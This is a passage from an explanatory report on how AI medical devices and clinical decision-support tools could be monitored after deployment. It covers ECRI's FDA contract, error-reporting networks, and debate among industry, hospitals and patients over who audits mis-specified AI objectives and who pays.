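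Large collections of records already exist. Epic's Cosmos, for example, pools records from health systems that agree to contribute, with names and other identifying details removed. According to Price, only those contributors can use it. Giving independent researchers access to a pool like this could shorten the delay before an outside test.

### What ECRI and others are building

The FDA's device centre has hired ECRI to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Schabacker described the contract on 18 November 2026 but did not give its value, timetable or the names of any hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to a Taiwanese summary of trade-press coverage (康, 2026), hospitals that join an advisory group will supply 12 months of data. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish results on a website.

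*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that recruitment of hospitals will run until March 2027. If data collection begins only then, it will finish in spring 2028.

Much depends on what ECRI measures. Its laboratory could run paired patients, and the hospitals could supply measures of health for label audits. But Yesil describes the goal as catching drift and problems with fitting AI into hospitals, and a dashboard designed for those could miss a wrong objective. The contract is for medical devices, so it would not cover tools like the cost-based score or the opioid alert. Hospitals that volunteer may also have more staff and better data than others.

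A second ECRI project covers more kinds of software. In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service started in 1972, to errors involving AI. The network accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI devices, including mistakes that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's specialists investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. The network had begun to receive reports by mid-November.

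This could fill some of the gaps in the FDA's database. Price cites a study in which five devices accounted for 98% of the adverse-event reports on AI devices. But somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. In response to another question, 9% said they knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

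The survey is too small, and its respondents too unusual, to show how common AI errors are. Still, a large share of respondents were unsure, which is a warning because a hospital would expect them to know.

The FDA is also paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop and test a "jury" of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). That is $1.29 per examination, including the research, and no team of radiologists could review so many for that price. But the models on the jury might share the faults of the model they are grading, especially if their developers trained them on similar text.

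Other plans would create permanent institutions. The Coalition for Health AI has recommended a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test models before and after hospitals adopt them. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, object that independent test programmes for every type of device would need massive investment. They propose a voluntary registry shared by hospitals that use the same device. Software in each hospital's record system would collect errors, safety events and signs of declining performance, then send summaries to the other members, the manufacturer and the FDA.

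Coleman and Pencina propose that, for some devices, hospitals periodically repeat the manufacturer's original tests, less often if a device proves stable. This would avoid the cost of assembling new test data but would keep any mistakes in the manufacturer's labels.

Their proposal concentrates on devices that may give different outputs for the same input and could cause meaningful harm. That is a sensible way to limit costs if the worry is unpredictability, but a device can pursue the wrong objective consistently. The cost-based score, for example, could have given the same patient the same misleading number every time.

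Any of these projects could find a problem that nobody has the power to fix. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they start using a tool, who can override it, who can suspend it across a unit and who can determine that it is safe to restart.

### Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

The FDA has consulted the public twice on these questions. In autumn 2025 it asked how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, and received more than 100 comments. Its 2026 paper on generative devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

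Device makers told the FDA in 2025 that it already had the rules it needed. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade group AdvaMed opposed new monitoring rules designed only for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that companies must already collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that don't meet their specifications and make improvements. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed warned duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation.

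Duplicate paperwork would be a waste, but a wrong objective may never trigger most of the existing duties. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, more helpfully noted that manufacturers already study device logs. If those logs include recommendations, counting them might require little new data.

Hospitals wanted vendors to monitor their own AI tools. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association said that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of what they sell, because hospitals often can't see how a model works. It asked for standards that set performance measures, define when a result should trigger further evaluation, and require vendors to tell users how the tools are performing. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, rather than clinicians, to do the monitoring.

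Requiring vendors to audit their own products would put the duty on the party with the most technical knowledge. But a vendor that chose a poor label is likely to use the same label in its audit, and it has a commercial reason not to look further. Hospitals also hold the patient records that a label audit needs. A workable division might have vendors supply the scores, hospitals supply the records, and someone independent choose the measure of health.

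The American Hospital Association also suggested adding fields to adverse-event reports for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it serves. Both would help with drift, but a field for the label the model was trained to predict would do more to help investigators recognise a wrong objective.

Patients asked for checks on effects that hospitals rarely count. According to MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient-rights group, told the FDA that people experience an AI error as extra visits or tests, confusion or distress. Adverse-event reports leave out most such harms. Counting extra visits could expose a tool that steers patients towards unnecessary care.

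Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI contributed to a decision about them and when a developer updated the model. This notice would have helped Sarah Meredith, who learned of the UK's liver score by accident.

In the 2026 consultation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the FDA's proposed grid for judging risk but wanted objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warned that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around them instead of reducing risk.

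The Chamber asked the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know their products well, but they have an interest in which outcome counts as success, so patients and independent clinicians need a say in choosing it.

The Chamber also suggests that the FDA consider the harm from sending patients to care they don't need, as well as the harm from failing to send them to care they do need. This would help reveal a tilt in a chatbot's referrals. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed emergencies.

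ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, called for manufacturer accountability and for joint federal and state "sandboxes" (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). A sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules, as Utah does. The state could make complete logs and access for auditors a condition of allowing a test.

A label audit could protect both patient privacy and trade secrets by following the registry that Coleman and Pencina propose, which would keep individual patients' records from manufacturers and the device's code from hospitals. The manufacturer would still have to disclose what its model predicts. A company might regard even that as a secret, but hospitals need to know it to judge whether a score suits their purpose.

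Paying for continuous monitoring is a harder problem. Price notes that insurers rarely cover the systems it requires. Hospitals with little money can't afford them, and richer ones may see no reason to buy them. The American Hospital Association says that some rural hospitals have not adopted AI tools because they lack the staff to oversee them. It wants federal agencies to consider grants and technical help.

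Vendors would probably pass some of the cost of monitoring on to hospitals. The association says companies already do this with the fees they pay for FDA review. Hospitals might still pay less in total, because a vendor can do the work once and spread the cost among its customers. The association also proposed that companies that submit detailed monitoring plans could, in return, get several uses of a product cleared with fewer applications.

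Coleman and Pencina think manufacturers would join a voluntary registry to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. These motives should work best for failures that a patient could trace to the device, and they give a company much less reason to look for a small bias that no patient could prove in court. Price suggests instead that Medicare could pay for the use of AI if hospitals share data on how it performs.

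### What would an exemption for decision support leave out?

The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make clear that monitoring standards would not apply to clinical decision support or administrative AI. It wanted the agency to concentrate on higher-risk tools for diagnosing and treating disease.

For much of this software, the request only restates the law, because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in 2016. But the association uses the exclusion of "certain" decision support tools to argue that decision support tools in general should be exempt. Some of them are legally devices, including software that doesn't let clinicians review the basis of its advice.

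The exemption would cover most tools with a documented or alleged wrong objective. The opioid alert was decision support. The cost-based score and nH Predict, the disputed tool that predicts nursing-home stays, perform tasks that the law treats as administrative or leaves to insurance rules. The status of Epic's sepsis model is less clear. It appears to be a device under the FDA's current guidance, but hospitals generally regard sepsis alerts as decision support, so a broad exemption could cover it too.

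The association's priorities would still cover some tools with wrong objectives, such as the chest X-ray programs that learned shortcuts. Devices may have more undiscovered cases, because few people have looked for effects on patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025, and found studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three. The documented cases therefore show that decision support can have a wrong objective, but not that it is more likely to have one than a device is.

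In support of its request, the association said that hospitals have limited staff and often build decision support for a problem that may last only six months, so monitoring could delay the tool or outlast it. That is a fair objection to heavy requirements for a small, temporary alert, but a weak one for the documented cases, in which the tools stayed in use for years. Six months can also be long enough to count recommendations and detect a shift.

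The association also relied on clinicians to review decision support's recommendations, but such review did little to correct the cost-based score. The association's own argument about opaque models also applies to decision support, because hospitals that can't see the flaws in a diagnostic device they have bought will have the same difficulty with a risk score from their records vendor.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues against both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

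A similar compromise could work more widely for decision support and administrative tools. Hospitals could exempt small or short-lived tools from extra duties. For a tool that affects thousands of patients, the developer would disclose its label and funding, and the hospital would count its recommendations. Only tools that decide who gets scarce care would also need a label audit. The FDA could not impose these duties on software that Congress has excluded from device law, but Medicare could make some of them a condition of payment.
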